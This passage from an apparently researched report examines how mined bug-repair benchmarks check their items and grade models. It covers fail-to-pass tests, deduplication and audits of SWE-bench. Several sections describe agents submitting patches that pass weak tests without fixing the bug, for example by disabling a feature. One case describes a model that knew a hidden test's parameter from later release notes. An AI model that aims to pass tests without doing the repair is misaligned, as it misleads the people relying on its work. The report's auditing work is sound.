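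Duplicates can affect scores far more than identical pairs do. Mashhadi and Hemmati trained CodeBERT on the larger version of ManySStuBs4J and measured an exact-match accuracy of 72 percent. When they removed repeated pairs of buggy and fixed code, leaving 24,488 of the 58,198 items, and retrained the model, accuracy fell to 23 percent. Memorisation does not explain the whole drop, because the second model also had less training data and faced a different mix of bugs.

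### Leaving correct code alone

One could defend identical pairs as a test of whether a model leaves working code alone, as good programmers do. This skill matters in practice because an agent that handles bug reports automatically will often meet a bug that someone has already fixed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that as many as 49 percent of bug reports can be duplicates.

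Accidental identical pairs are a poor way to test this skill, because nobody has checked that the code is correct. In the wrong-variable example, normalisation hid the bug, and the original line still needs a repair. The benchmark also presents every item as buggy, so a model that follows its instructions will look for something to change. When these items count towards a single repair score, a reader can't tell how much of it comes from fixing bugs rather than returning the input unchanged.

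Gloaguen and colleagues built the FixedBench test from 200 SWE-bench Verified items. They applied the developers' fix to each project, then gave the agent the original bug report. The correct response was to leave the program unchanged, although agents could still edit tests and documentation. Five models released by spring 2026 made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases, even with access to a project history whose latest commit contained the fix.

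How often GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone depended heavily on its instructions. It did so in 60.5 percent of cases when it received only the report, 36.5 percent when the prompt told it to edit the code, and 47.5 percent when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug first. The figure rose to 88.5 percent when the prompt also said that it could stop if there was nothing to fix.

But the same prompt also made agents more likely to leave the code alone when it still had a bug. In a second test, the researchers applied an incorrect patch from a weaker model to 150 items, so that the code still needed fixing. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 77.3 percent of cases with the plain report, and in 93.6 percent with the prompt that allowed it to stop. This prompt would look like a clear improvement if it were judged only on the no-change items.

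A benchmark therefore needs to report separate scores for programs that need a repair and programs that are already correct. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) measure a repair rate, the probability that an incorrect program becomes correct after one round of editing, and a damage rate, the probability that a correct program becomes incorrect. They repeatedly asked two small, older models to find and fix bugs in C++ contest entries, and used hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrote whole programs, its repair rate was 10 percent for entries that began incorrect, and its damage rate was 17 percent for entries that began correct. When it made one small replacement at a time, the repair rate was 2 percent and the damage rate was 29 percent.

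These results come from a setting without tests or any memory of earlier rounds, and stronger models may do much better. The experiment also produced a real copy baseline. When Wang-Lin and colleagues adjusted the internal activations of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to make it less likely to treat code as buggy, it stopped editing altogether. This preserved every correct program and repaired none of the incorrect ones.

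Mined benchmarks can already supply such a test, because each valid before/after pair contains a buggy version and a fixed one. An evaluator could present the two versions as separate items, tell the model that the code may or may not contain a bug, and award a point only if the model repairs the buggy version and leaves the fixed one working. A model that always copies its input would score zero, because it would never repair the buggy version.

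## Checking items by running the code

Comparing the text of two versions shows whether they differ, but not whether the change repairs anything. Running both versions gives more direct evidence. If a test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, the commit changed behaviour that the test checks. Makers of executable benchmarks therefore use fail-to-pass tests both to select items and to grade models' answers.

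### The procedure

The check starts from a commit that changes both the program and its tests. A script separates the two kinds of change and then proceeds as follows:

1. Rebuild the environment, meaning the operating system, language version and libraries that the project needed at the time.
2. Add the commit's new and changed tests to the old code and run them along with the existing ones.
3. Run the same tests on the new code.
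4. Compare the two results test by test.
5. Repeat the runs and discard tests whose results vary.
6. Keep the item only if at least one test went from fail to pass.

Adding the new tests to the old code is essential, because a project's existing tests usually pass on its existing code. In the delivery example, nobody had tested an order of exactly 50 before the customer complained. The bug shows up only when the new test runs on the old method:

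| Test | Old code (`>`) | New code (`>=`) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 50, fee should be 0 | Fails | Passes | Fail-to-pass |
| Order of 80, fee should be 0 | Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass |
| Order of 20, fee should be 5 | Passes | Passes | Pass-to-pass |

Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Next*, a collection of Python tasks for training coding agents, use a stricter version of the last step. They consider the tests that have a result in both runs and form two sets:

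- improved = tests that did not pass on the old code and pass on the new code
- regressed = tests that passed on the old code and do not pass on the new code

They keep a pair of versions only if the improved set has at least one member and the regressed set is empty. This also removes commits that repair one thing and visibly break another.

The repeated runs guard against unstable, or "flaky", tests. Suppose a test passes half the time for reasons unrelated to the commit, such as network delays. Even if the two versions are identical, it will fail on the first and pass on the second in a quarter of cases. With five runs on each version, the chance of five failures followed by five passes is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. Repetition works less well against tests that rarely fail. A test that fails one time in ten will pass five runs in a row 59 percent of the time. For RunBugRun, the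 dataset of programming contest entries, Prenner and Robbes ran the fixed programs in the test and validation sets at least five times each and removed any that ever failed. Most of the instability came from memory errors in C and C++.

Once the item is packaged, two controls test the grader. The reference patch must pass, and an empty patch, which changes nothing, must fail. These controls are needed because the earlier runs used the developers' complete commit, and the finished item often contains only part of it. In *CI-Repair-Bench*, for example, Muna, Rafi and Chen (2026) cut each developer's commit down to the smallest set of changes that still repairs the failure, then ran the project's checks again on the trimmed patch. If they had cut too much, the reference patch would have failed. The empty patch exposes a grader that accepts unrepaired code, for example because it runs only tests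 the old code already passed.

### Which errors the check removes

The check is much better at removing items without any repair than at judging how good a repair is:

| Error | Removed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identical pair | Yes | The same program gives the same results, apart from unstable tests |
| Trivial edit | Usually | Tests of behaviour are unaffected, but some tests depend on a name or a text |
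| Commit that fixes nothing | Sometimes | A new feature with its own tests also goes from fail to pass |
| Partial fix | Rarely | The developer's tests tend to cover the part that the developer repaired |
| Tangled commit | No | The tests show that the commit contains a relevant change, not which lines make it |

Prenner and Robbes give an example of a trivial edit that the check would remove. TSSB-3M, the large collection of Python changes, contains an item marked "likely bug" in which a developer only updated the year in a copyright notice. This change is very unlikely to make a failing test pass. The check may not remove a corrected error message, however. If a test compares the whole message with the expected text, correcting "Negativ total" to "Negative total" produces a fail-to-pass test. The item then stays in the benchmark, although few people would call the change a bug fix.

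Partial fixes are difficult to catch because the same developer often writes the fix and the test. Someone who forgets that the mobile app has its own copy of the delivery rule will probably forget to test the app too. The website test then goes from fail to pass, and the check keeps the item. A ban on regressions helps only if an older test covers what the commit broke. The first attempted fix for `col`, the Linux text filter, would turn a test with empty input from fail to pass, but it also made the program drop a single line that has no line break. The check would reject the commit only if the suite also tested such a line.

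Builders need an extra step to isolate the fix in a tangled commit. Muna and her colleagues add the relevant changes to the failing version bit by bit and rerun the checks. This can show that a smaller patch is sufficient, but the result depends on how much the checks cover, so a line that handles an untested case will look unnecessary.

### A rename that passes the check

A pure rename can pass the whole procedure. Suppose the shop's developer changes the name of the delivery method and nothing else:

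```diff
-    public int deliveryFee(int orderTotal) {
+    public int shippingFee(int orderTotal) {
```

The existing test calls the method by name, so the developer has to update it in the same commit:

```diff
-    assertEquals(0, shop.deliveryFee(80));
+    assertEquals(0, shop.shippingFee(80));
```

The check now adds the updated test to the old code. The old code has no method called `shippingFee`, so the test doesn't compile. It compiles and passes on the new code. A script that records only "passed" and "did not pass" will report the test as fail-to-pass, even though every customer pays the same fee as before.

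The two controls do not help, because the reference patch contains the new name and passes, while the empty patch lacks it and fails. Repeating the runs does not help either, since the compiler rejects the test every time without the new name.

The SWE-Next rule appears to be open to this error because it treats every result other than a pass as a failure. With the rename, the individual tests have no result on the old code, because the Python test runner stops before reaching them when a test file imports a name that does not exist. The rule requires a result in both runs, but when no test appears in both, which Liang and colleagues say can happen after refactorings, their script compares whole test files instead. A file that could not load on the old code and passes on the new code could then count as an improvement.

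The remedy is to record why each test failed on the old code:

| Result on the old code | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Failed assertion: expected 0, got 5 | The program ran and gave the wrong answer |
| Crash inside the program | Probably a fault, since the crash may be the reported bug |
| Compile error or failed import in the test | The test did not examine the program's behaviour |
| Test calls a method that does not exist | The same, although in Python it looks like an ordinary crash |

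The last row needs care because a Java compiler finds a missing method before the program starts, but Python doesn't find it until it reaches the call. Python then raises an error much like those that real bugs cause, so the script has to check whether the missing name is one that the commit introduced.

A missing name is a warning sign, not proof that the commit is a pure rename. The developer might have renamed the method and corrected `>` to `>=` at the same time. The updated test would again fail to compile on the old code, but this time there is a real bug. To distinguish the two cases, one can give the old code the new name as well:

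```java
public int shippingFee(int orderTotal) {
    return deliveryFee(orderTotal);
}
```

With this addition, the updated test can run on the old code. If the commit was a pure rename, the test with an order of 80 passes on both versions, no fail-to-pass test remains, and the item can be removed. If the commit also corrected the comparison and added a test with an order of 50, that test compiles on the old code but fails because the result is 5 instead of 0, so the item is a valid repair. BugBuilder similarly reapplies a commit's refactorings to the old code before looking for the fix. Static refactoring detectors could supply the pairs of old and new names.

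The extra method also corrects the lists of tests. In Java, one missing name can stop every test in a module from compiling, so even tests unrelated to the commit seem to go from fail to pass. Once the code compiles, those tests are listed as pass-to-pass again.

The method does not work if the new name has no old counterpart. For example, a developer might fix the threshold by writing a new method, `hasFreeDelivery`, and test only that method. Someone then has to read the change or write a test that calls the older `deliveryFee` method.

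Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read every candidate for *Vul4Py*, a benchmark of security repairs in Python. A test had to check behaviour relevant to security, match the scenario in the published vulnerability report, and fail on the old code because of the fault rather than "incidental setup". They discarded tests that developers had changed only as part of a refactoring or only by renaming a fixture (the prepared data a test uses). Reading every candidate is slow, but it also catches new features.

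### How many items survive

Even items that people have reviewed can fail when someone runs them again. Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024) built *TDD-Bench Verified*, a benchmark in which a model reads an issue and writes a test for it before seeing any fix. They started with the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, which software engineers had already screened. They dropped 7 because they could not recreate the environment, and another 44 because the developers' own tests either did not go from fail to pass or did not run any of the changed lines, which left 449 items.

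The 44 failures are about 9 percent of the items that could run, which is surprising because SWE-bench had already required a fail-to-pass test. They may have failed in part because the two benchmarks run different tests. SWE-bench runs whole test files, while TDD-Bench Verified runs only the tests that the developers added or changed in the pull request. If the only test that goes from fail to pass is an older one in the same file, the item qualifies for SWE-bench but not for TDD-Bench Verified. The 44 therefore can't all be counted as invalid repair items.

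The requirement that tests run the changed lines is a useful addition to the pass and fail results. Ahmed and colleagues measure it as follows:

coverage = (deleted lines run on the old code + added lines run on the new code) / (all deleted and added lines)

In the delivery fix, the developer deleted one line and added one. The test with an order of 50 runs both lines, so its coverage is 100 percent. The test with an order of 80 also runs both, but it passes on the faulty code. A test can therefore reach the change without being able to detect the bug. Coverage is mainly useful for exposing tests that go from fail to pass for a reason unrelated to the edited code.

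Yields are far lower when a script starts with unscreened commits. Liang and colleagues ran 102,582 pairs of versions from merged pull requests in Python projects:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| No improvement in the tests | 74.5% |
| Tests crashed, timed out or gave no comparable results | 20.8% |
| Environment could not be set up | 2.5% |
| At least one test improved and none regressed | 2.2% |

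They call the pairs with no improvement "not better" and those in the last row "better". Only the 2,308 "better" pairs went into the dataset.

"Not better" means that the available tests showed no improvement, which may be because the commit did nothing or because the tests did not cover what it changed. The 74.5 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many commits are trivial. In Black, a program that formats Python code, the researchers found 293 "not better" commits, one setup failure and no "better" commits. One of the 293 made Black preserve the line endings of a file that it reformats. This changes what the program does, and anyone whose files had been altered would call it a fix. However, the two runs had only one test in common, and its result did not improve.

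### Build failures and automatic project checks

Besides running a test suite, a miner can check that a fault has gone by replaying failed runs from continuous integration. Many projects use this kind of service, which builds the program and runs a set of automatic checks whenever someone submits a change, and keeps logs of the runs that fail.

In *ComBench*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested repairs to code that would not compile. They collected 11,767 logs of failed jobs from four large C and C++ projects, including Bitcoin and the compiler project LLVM, and extracted 4,960 compilation errors. They looked for repairs in later commits that passed the checks, ignoring any that had just deleted the file with the error. They found suitable repairs for 417 errors, or 262 after removing duplicates. For 200 of these, they were able to rebuild the original environment, reproduce the error,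 and compile the program after applying the repair.

The most common category in this benchmark, with 85 of the 200 items, is declaration errors, such as using a name that the program has not defined. In an ordinary benchmark, the resulting compile error exposes a false repair, but here it is what the model has to fix.

Running a compiler shows conclusively whether code compiles, but most people mean more than that by a repair. GPT-5 produced code that compiled for 146 of the 200 items, and the researchers judged 82 of these patches correct. In one incorrect patch, the model replaced an undefined error code in the security library OpenSSL with a general one from nearby code. The program then compiled but sent a misleading alert to the computer at the other end of the connection.

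CI-Repair-Bench replays the complete set of checks for 567 failures in 103 Python projects. These checks can include both tests and linters, which enforce style rules. If a project rejects code with badly ordered imports, reordering them makes a failed run pass. This would be a trivial edit in a bug repair benchmark, but it counts as a repair here because the task is to make the project's checks pass. Muna and colleagues report results separately for 12 types of failure, so readers can distinguish formatting from harder problems such as incompatible libraries.

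### Paired tests for security fixes

In security repair, a single fail-to-pass test is particularly easy to satisfy in the wrong way. If attackers can misuse a file upload, a patch that disables all uploads will stop them. Vul4Py therefore requires two kinds of test for each of its 100 vulnerabilities. An exploit test must fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one, and the project's ordinary functional tests must pass on both.

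Six repair systems produced 119 patches that passed the exploit test, but 15 of these failed the functional tests. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 15 may be correct patches that broke a fragile test. They read the 104 patches that passed both kinds of test and judged 98 equivalent to the developers' fixes. The other six left out conditions that the tests did not cover.

The same pairing also helps to select items, since the benchmark excludes any developer's fix that breaks the functional tests. Unlike several earlier security benchmarks for Python, Vul4Py requires functional tests for every item, not just when a project supplies them.

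### Contest programs

RunBugRun applies the check to programs that people submitted to contest websites. Each site had already accepted or rejected every program, so a rejected program and a later accepted one by the same person form a natural pair. Prenner and Robbes still reran every program. They dropped a pair if the supposedly buggy program passed all available tests or the supposedly fixed one failed any. They also removed programs that did not compile, because they wanted logic errors, not syntax errors.

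The websites' own tests were secret, so the researchers collected others. They extracted 9,082 examples from the problem descriptions and took 331,834 tests from an existing dataset. For 111 problems that still had few tests, they generated random inputs and ran between 10 and 15 accepted programs on each. If all the programs gave the same output, they took it as the correct answer. This is a reasonable way to get more tests, though if all the sampled programs made the same mistake, their wrong output would be recorded as correct.

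One advantage of contest tests over tests from commits is that they apply to everyone who attempts the problem, so they are not tailored to one person's fix. They also do not depend on names inside the program, because they only supply input and compare output. A pure rename would therefore give identical results on both versions. However, skill at repairing such short programs may not carry over to large projects.

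### Proofs instead of tests

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its users write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. If the assistant accepts a proof, the proof establishes the theorem as stated, which is a stronger guarantee than passing tests, since tests only sample what a program does. Libraries of formal proofs also have version histories, which researchers can mine for repairs.

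*Proof Repair Infrastructure for Supervised Models* (Reichel, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset for the proof assistant Coq, built by matching old and new versions of definitions and proofs across commits. The first public sample, the *PRISM Proof Repair Dataset* (2023), contained about 200 unique changes and had not yet been deduplicated.

The proof assistant can fully check the new proof, but that doesn't show that the old one needed repair. Proofs usually break because something around them changes, such as a definition or the name of a lemma (a smaller result that the proof uses). The old proof presumably passed in its old setting, so running it there can't show whether the change broke it. The check has to run the old proof with the new definitions and confirm that the assistant rejects it, which is a form of the empty-patch control. If the assistant still accepts the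 old proof, the developer may only have shortened a working proof, and a model could solve the item by returning its input.

Renames also have a different status in proof repair. If a library renames a lemma, the proof assistant rejects every proof that still cites the old name, so updating the citation is a real repair, even if an easy one.

*APE-Bench I* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from Mathlib4, the main mathematical library for the proof assistant Lean. The researchers divided 19,867 commits into more than 185,000 smaller edits and kept 10,928. They removed edits that changed only comments or the order of imports, and those in which more than 80 percent of the changes affected only whitespace or blank lines. For the test set, they also excluded tasks they had labelled superficial or very easy. They then compiled the code as it stood after each remaining edit, using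 the matching version of the library, but did not compile the code from before the edit.

A fail-to-pass rule would not suit this benchmark, because its tasks include new features and refactorings as well as bug fixes. In many tasks the old file probably compiled already, so a model could leave it unchanged and still pass if the compiler were the only check. Xin and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether each compiled answer did what the instruction asked. This second check lowered the scores of some models considerably. With 16 attempts per task, o3-mini produced an answer that compiled for 20.1 percent of tasks, but an answer that passed both checks for only 8.6 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two figures were 18.8 and 18.0 percent.

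### The cost of running everything

Rebuilding old software takes a lot of computing time and storage. Prenner and Robbes recorded over 130 million program runs, which took several weeks. Liang and colleagues did far fewer runs and finished them in 30 hours by letting all commits from the same project and three-month period share an environment. The shared environments took 639 gigabytes of storage, compared with an estimated 30.8 terabytes for a separate environment per pair.

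An item that works today can also stop working when libraries disappear from download sites or hosting services retire old systems. Muna and colleagues periodically rerun their items and replace obsolete components with the nearest version that still works. If the replacement causes new failures, they add the necessary changes to the reference patch. This keeps the item usable, but the reference patch is no longer entirely the developers' work.

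### Fixes that leave no test

The more serious drawback is that a fix for a real bug is excluded if it has no suitable test. The surviving items are therefore a biased sample of repairs, drawn disproportionately from projects whose developers write tests and from bugs that a test can reproduce quickly and reliably. A fault that appears only under heavy load, on unusual hardware or in a screen's layout is less likely to have such a test. In SWE-Next, only 311 of the 3,971 projects contributed any items.

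Vul4Py's selection requirements are each reasonable, but together they narrow the set of vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability needed evidence of a working exploit, a link to exactly one fixing commit, and a fix that added or changed tests. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that the exploit requirement favours libraries for web development and for converting data between formats. They did not measure whether the excluded vulnerabilities would have been harder or easier, so any effect on scores could go in either direction.

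Looking only at merged code introduces another bias. When continuous integration blocks a faulty change, the developer usually corrects it before the merge, so the fault may never reach the permanent history. ComBench recovers some of these cases from logs, but the repair is often on a temporary branch that the developer later deletes. This may be one reason ComBench found a repair for only 417 of 4,960 errors.

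Requiring tests therefore makes each item more likely to be a real repair, but makes the set less likely to represent repairs in general. Reporting how many candidates were lost at each step and why, as SWE-Next and ComBench do, can reduce the problem. Checking a sample of the rejected fixes by hand would be better still, because it could show whether they differ in kind from those that were kept.

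### Tests written after the report

Most fail-to-pass tests in these benchmarks were written after the bug was reported. SWE-bench takes them from the pull request that resolved the issue, and Vul4Py from the commit that fixed the vulnerability. The developers who wrote the tests already knew what was wrong and usually how they would fix it.

Many older repair systems run the tests and look for the fault in the lines that failing tests execute. If a benchmark gives them a test that was added with the fix, they start with a precise demonstration of the bug that the developers did not have. SWE-bench removes this advantage by hiding the tests and supplying only the issue. But hidden tests may reflect choices that the developers made while writing their fix, such as a method name that isn't in the issue.

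Many pull requests have no usable issue, so in SWE-Next a language model can write one from the code change and the failing tests. An issue written this way does not provide an independent standard of correct behaviour. If a pure rename had passed the check, the model might describe the missing name as a fault, and the finished item would look more convincing than the original commit.

An alternative is to write tests from the original report, without looking at the fix. On TDD-Bench Verified, which measures how well models do this, GPT-4o wrote a successful fail-to-pass test for 23.6 percent of the issues, the best result among the three models that Ahmed and colleagues tried in 2024. Stronger models could perhaps use this method to recover fixes whose developers wrote no test. The generated tests would need the same scrutiny as developers' tests, including checking why they failed on the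 old code.

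## Tests that accept incomplete fixes, and tests that reject correct ones

A test that fails on the old code and passes on the developers' repair may still accept a patch that fixes only part of the bug, or reject one that fixes all of it in a different way from the developers. Either error can occur in an item whose bug and fix are both real.

### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the benchmark's tests, and correct if the program then behaves as it should for every valid input. For example, a delivery patch is plausible but incorrect if it passes tests with orders of 50 and 80 and wrongly charges for delivery on an order of 55.

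Older repair tools produced many such patches. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, cite an inspection of 84 plausible patches for Defects4J bugs that found only 11 correct. In another study they cite, most plausible patches amounted to deleting the feature that contained the bug. Those tools searched for any patch that passed the visible tests, so their failure rates may not apply to SWE-bench, which hides its tests.

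To show that a plausible patch is wrong, an auditor needs another source for the right answer. According to Wu and colleagues, the usual sources are an existing test, a new test written from the requirements, the reference patch, or a human reviewer. The reference patch is convenient because an auditor can run it on any input, but some of its behaviour may be incidental to the issue. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a difference from the reference as a reason to investigate, and as strong evidence of an error only if the input is legitimate and the expected result follows from the requirement.

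### Reading the patches that passed

An early audit relied on human readers. For *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined the successes of SWE-agent with GPT-4, which was then at the top of the SWE-bench leaderboard. The published results listed 286 of the 2,294 tasks as resolved, but the logs confirmed that all tests had passed for only 251. Three of the researchers independently compared each of these 251 patches with the issue and the reference patch:

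| Judgement | Patches | Share of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments gave away the solution | 82 | 32.67% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.74% |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.75% |
| Changed different files or functions from the reference | 9 | 3.59% |
| Correct, but different from the reference | 76 | 30.27% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the reference | 15 | 5.98% |

The researchers blamed weak tests for 78 patches (31.08 percent), which were incomplete fixes, incorrect fixes or changes in different places. When they accepted only the remaining 91 patches that did not benefit from a leaked solution, the system's success rate fell from 12.47 percent to 3.97 percent.

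Weak tests account for less than half of that fall. The rate drops by 8.5 percentage points, from 286 of 2,294 to 91 of 2,294. Leaked solutions account for 3.6 points, weak tests for 3.4, and the 35 successes with no confirming log for 1.5. A later passage in *SWE-Bench+* gives the corrected rate as 5.49 percent. That matches 126 of 2,294, so the figure appears to include the 35 unconfirmed successes as correct.

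The leaked solutions are not evidence of wrong grades, because a patch copied from the issue text may repair the bug perfectly well.

Some of the judgements on weak tests are also open to question. Correct patches sometimes edit a different file from the one the developers edited, so this difference alone does not make a patch wrong. Aleithan and colleagues also give a patch to Django's `OrderedSet` class as an example of an incorrect fix. The reference patch reverses a dictionary, while the model's patch reverses the dictionary's keys, and Aleithan and colleagues state that the two produce entirely different outputs. But in current versions of Python, reversing a dictionary yields its keys in reverse order, so on this description the two patches may do the same thing.

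The researchers found similar problems in SWE-bench Verified, although engineers had screened its tasks. The same system passed 112 of the 500 tasks, but the researchers judged 25 of those patches incorrect or incomplete. The engineers had looked mainly for unclear descriptions and overly strict tests, which helps explain why weak tests remained.

Aleithan and colleagues then collected 548 newer issues and excluded those that revealed their solution, which removed the leaks but left the weak tests. A simple GPT-4 system without an agent's tools passed 23 of these tasks, but the researchers accepted only 4 of its patches. They rejected 16 of the other 19 because the patch changed different files or functions from the original fix, which is their least reliable reason for rejecting a patch.

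### Tests that nobody ran or counted

Some wrong patches pass only because the benchmark leaves out tests that the project already has. SWE-bench runs the test files that the developers changed in the pull request and ignores the rest. Wang and colleagues ran the projects' complete test suites on 877 plausible patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They ignored tests of coding style and repeated the relevant tests 20 times to exclude unstable ones. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8 percent) failed a test that the reference patch passed. Removing these patches lowers the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

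In one of these cases, a Django issue required session data to be stored in an older format under a particular setting. An agent's patch passed the tests in the files the developers had changed, but a test in another file showed that Django's own decoding method could not read the data the patch produced. Running such tests takes little work, because the developers have already written them.

A benchmark can also run a test and then misread the result. SWE-bench uses short scripts called parsers to extract each test's name and result from a log. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the parsers often failed when a log entry ran over more than one line. In one Django task, the parser recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test and lost the real name.

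Correcting the parsers changed the lists of graded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of bug fixes. Only a minority of these tasks had wrongly accepted patches, but there were 79 such patches in Verified and 64 in Lite. Each had failed a test that the developers had written and the benchmark had run.

### New tests that expose incomplete fixes

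*UTBoost* also used GPT-4o to write extra tests. When the reference patch and an agent's patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. This method can work only for tasks that at least one agent has passed, because otherwise there is no plausible patch to compare.

One task is to make the plotting library Seaborn handle missing data when it fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The original test covers only the case where both x and y have missing values. An agent's patch deleted the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test, but failed a new one in which only x had a missing value.

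Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 26 tasks with insufficient tests in Verified and 23 in Lite. New tests rejected 92 of the 584 agent patches that had passed on the Verified tasks (15.8 percent) and 170 of the 599 that had passed on the Lite tasks (28.4 percent). These rates apply only to tasks already known to have weak tests. The new tests and the parser corrections together exposed 169 wrongly accepted patches in Verified and 176 in Lite, counting patches caught by both only once.

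Wang and colleagues searched for differences more systematically with a tool, PatchDiff. It traces the functions that lead to the code a patch changed, then prompts a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff found a difference from the reference in 260 of the 877 plausible patches (29.6 percent).

The researchers then read a sample of 77 of those 260 patches. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not reach a verdict on the other 51. Half of the 22 incorrect patches did what the issue asked but broke something else. For example, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates.

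The undecided cases mostly involved behaviour that the issue did not specify. One issue was about a crash in the plotting library Matplotlib when a user saved a figure to a file in a certain way. The agent's patch prevented the crash by discarding the figure's link to its display window, and the link was still missing when the user loaded the figure again. With the reference patch, the link remained available, but the issue did not specify whether it should.

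From the sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0 percent of the plausible patches are incorrect. They apply the rate of 22 in 77 to all 260 patches and add 23 that failed the developers' tests but did not appear in PatchDiff's comparison. They put the average inflation at 6.4 points in the body of the article and 6.2 in the abstract. The estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all were incorrect, the share would be about 31 percent. Inspecting more patches would narrow this range only a little, because the uncertainty comes mainly from what the issues don't specify.

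### When the new tests are wrong too

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, report the largest correction to SWE-bench Verified. Boxi Yu led both this work and *UTBoost*, but the newer method searches much harder for gaps in the tests:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests for the issue, then adds more for any lines connected with the repair that no test has yet run.
2. It writes variants of the reference patch with subtle faults that the original tests miss.
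3. Three language models vote on whether each variant really behaves differently from the reference.
4. If a faulty variant passes all the tests so far, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it. If a harmless variant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

One issue in the astronomy library Astropy required a file reader to accept "NO", which marks missing data, in any mix of upper and lower case. A faulty variant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". The existing tests used only "NO" and "no", so the variant passed until GPT-5 added a test with "No".

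The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8 percent) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The best agent's score fell from 78.80 to 62.20 percent, and the average fall was 14.56 points.

They classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. One example of faulty logic concerns the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages. According to the issue, the button creates a new record, so it should require permission to add records, not permission to change them. The agent's patch required both. The original tests included no user who could add records but not change them.

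Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. *SWE-ABS* inspected the results for all 500 tasks and found that the new tests for 53 of them enforced details of the reference patch. For example, the testing tool pytest used to crash under a strict setting when it displayed binary data. The developers' fix also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test failed any patch whose output was longer, even though the issue had not mentioned length.

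The 2,184 rejections come from a second run, after the researchers had corrected the tests for these 53 tasks. Excluding these tasks gives 1,683 rejections (15.2 percent of the patches) and an average fall of 11.22 points. This estimate is more cautious because it does not rely on the corrected tests, but it also omits any wrong patches those tests caught.

Even the cautious estimate depends on how one reads the issues. In another Django task, the issue was a request to refactor the code that passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The reference patch first converts the password to text, and a single new test with a numeric password rejected 25 patches that had left out this step. Numeric passwords may be worth supporting, but readers could easily disagree about whether the issue required it. Yu, Cao and colleagues counted such patches as wrong, whereas Wang and colleagues often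 left such cases undecided.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Audits of passing patches can't find correct patches that the tests rejected, so OpenAI started with failures in its audit of February 2026. It selected 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4 percent of these tasks, or about 82.

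The most common flaw, found in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool in the code checker Pylint read Python's type hints. The developers solved it with a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name. The name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that makes the tool read type hints by other means fails before any test of its behaviour runs.

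In a further 18.8 percent of the audited tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark gives the model only one of these issues but uses the tests for all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited tasks that o3, a strong model, often failed, so the 59.4 percent error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the engineers' judgements are right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4 percent, are flawed. The 362 tasks outside the audit probably contain few tests that reject correct patches, because o3 passed them reliably. They may contain many tests that are too weak, which an audit of failures would miss.

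A strict test can pass a model that has seen the answer in training and fail one that only repairs the bug. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from Django's later release notes.

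### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was designed to be a better test, with longer tasks and added lists of requirements. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too, and an automatic filter that examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

OpenAI had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran tests and explored each project, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. The published estimate of about 30 percent lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

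The two reviews differed most on weak tests. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1 percent (30 tasks) in the agent review. Weak tests are harder to spot than overly strict ones, because a reviewer can see a sensible patch fail a strict test but has to imagine a wrong patch that would pass a weak one.

### Which error is more common

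Dan and colleagues provide the most detailed count of both kinds of error in their revision, SWE-Bench Pro V2. They assigned each of the 480 tasks that they repaired or discarded to a single category, according to its main defect:

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Total | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
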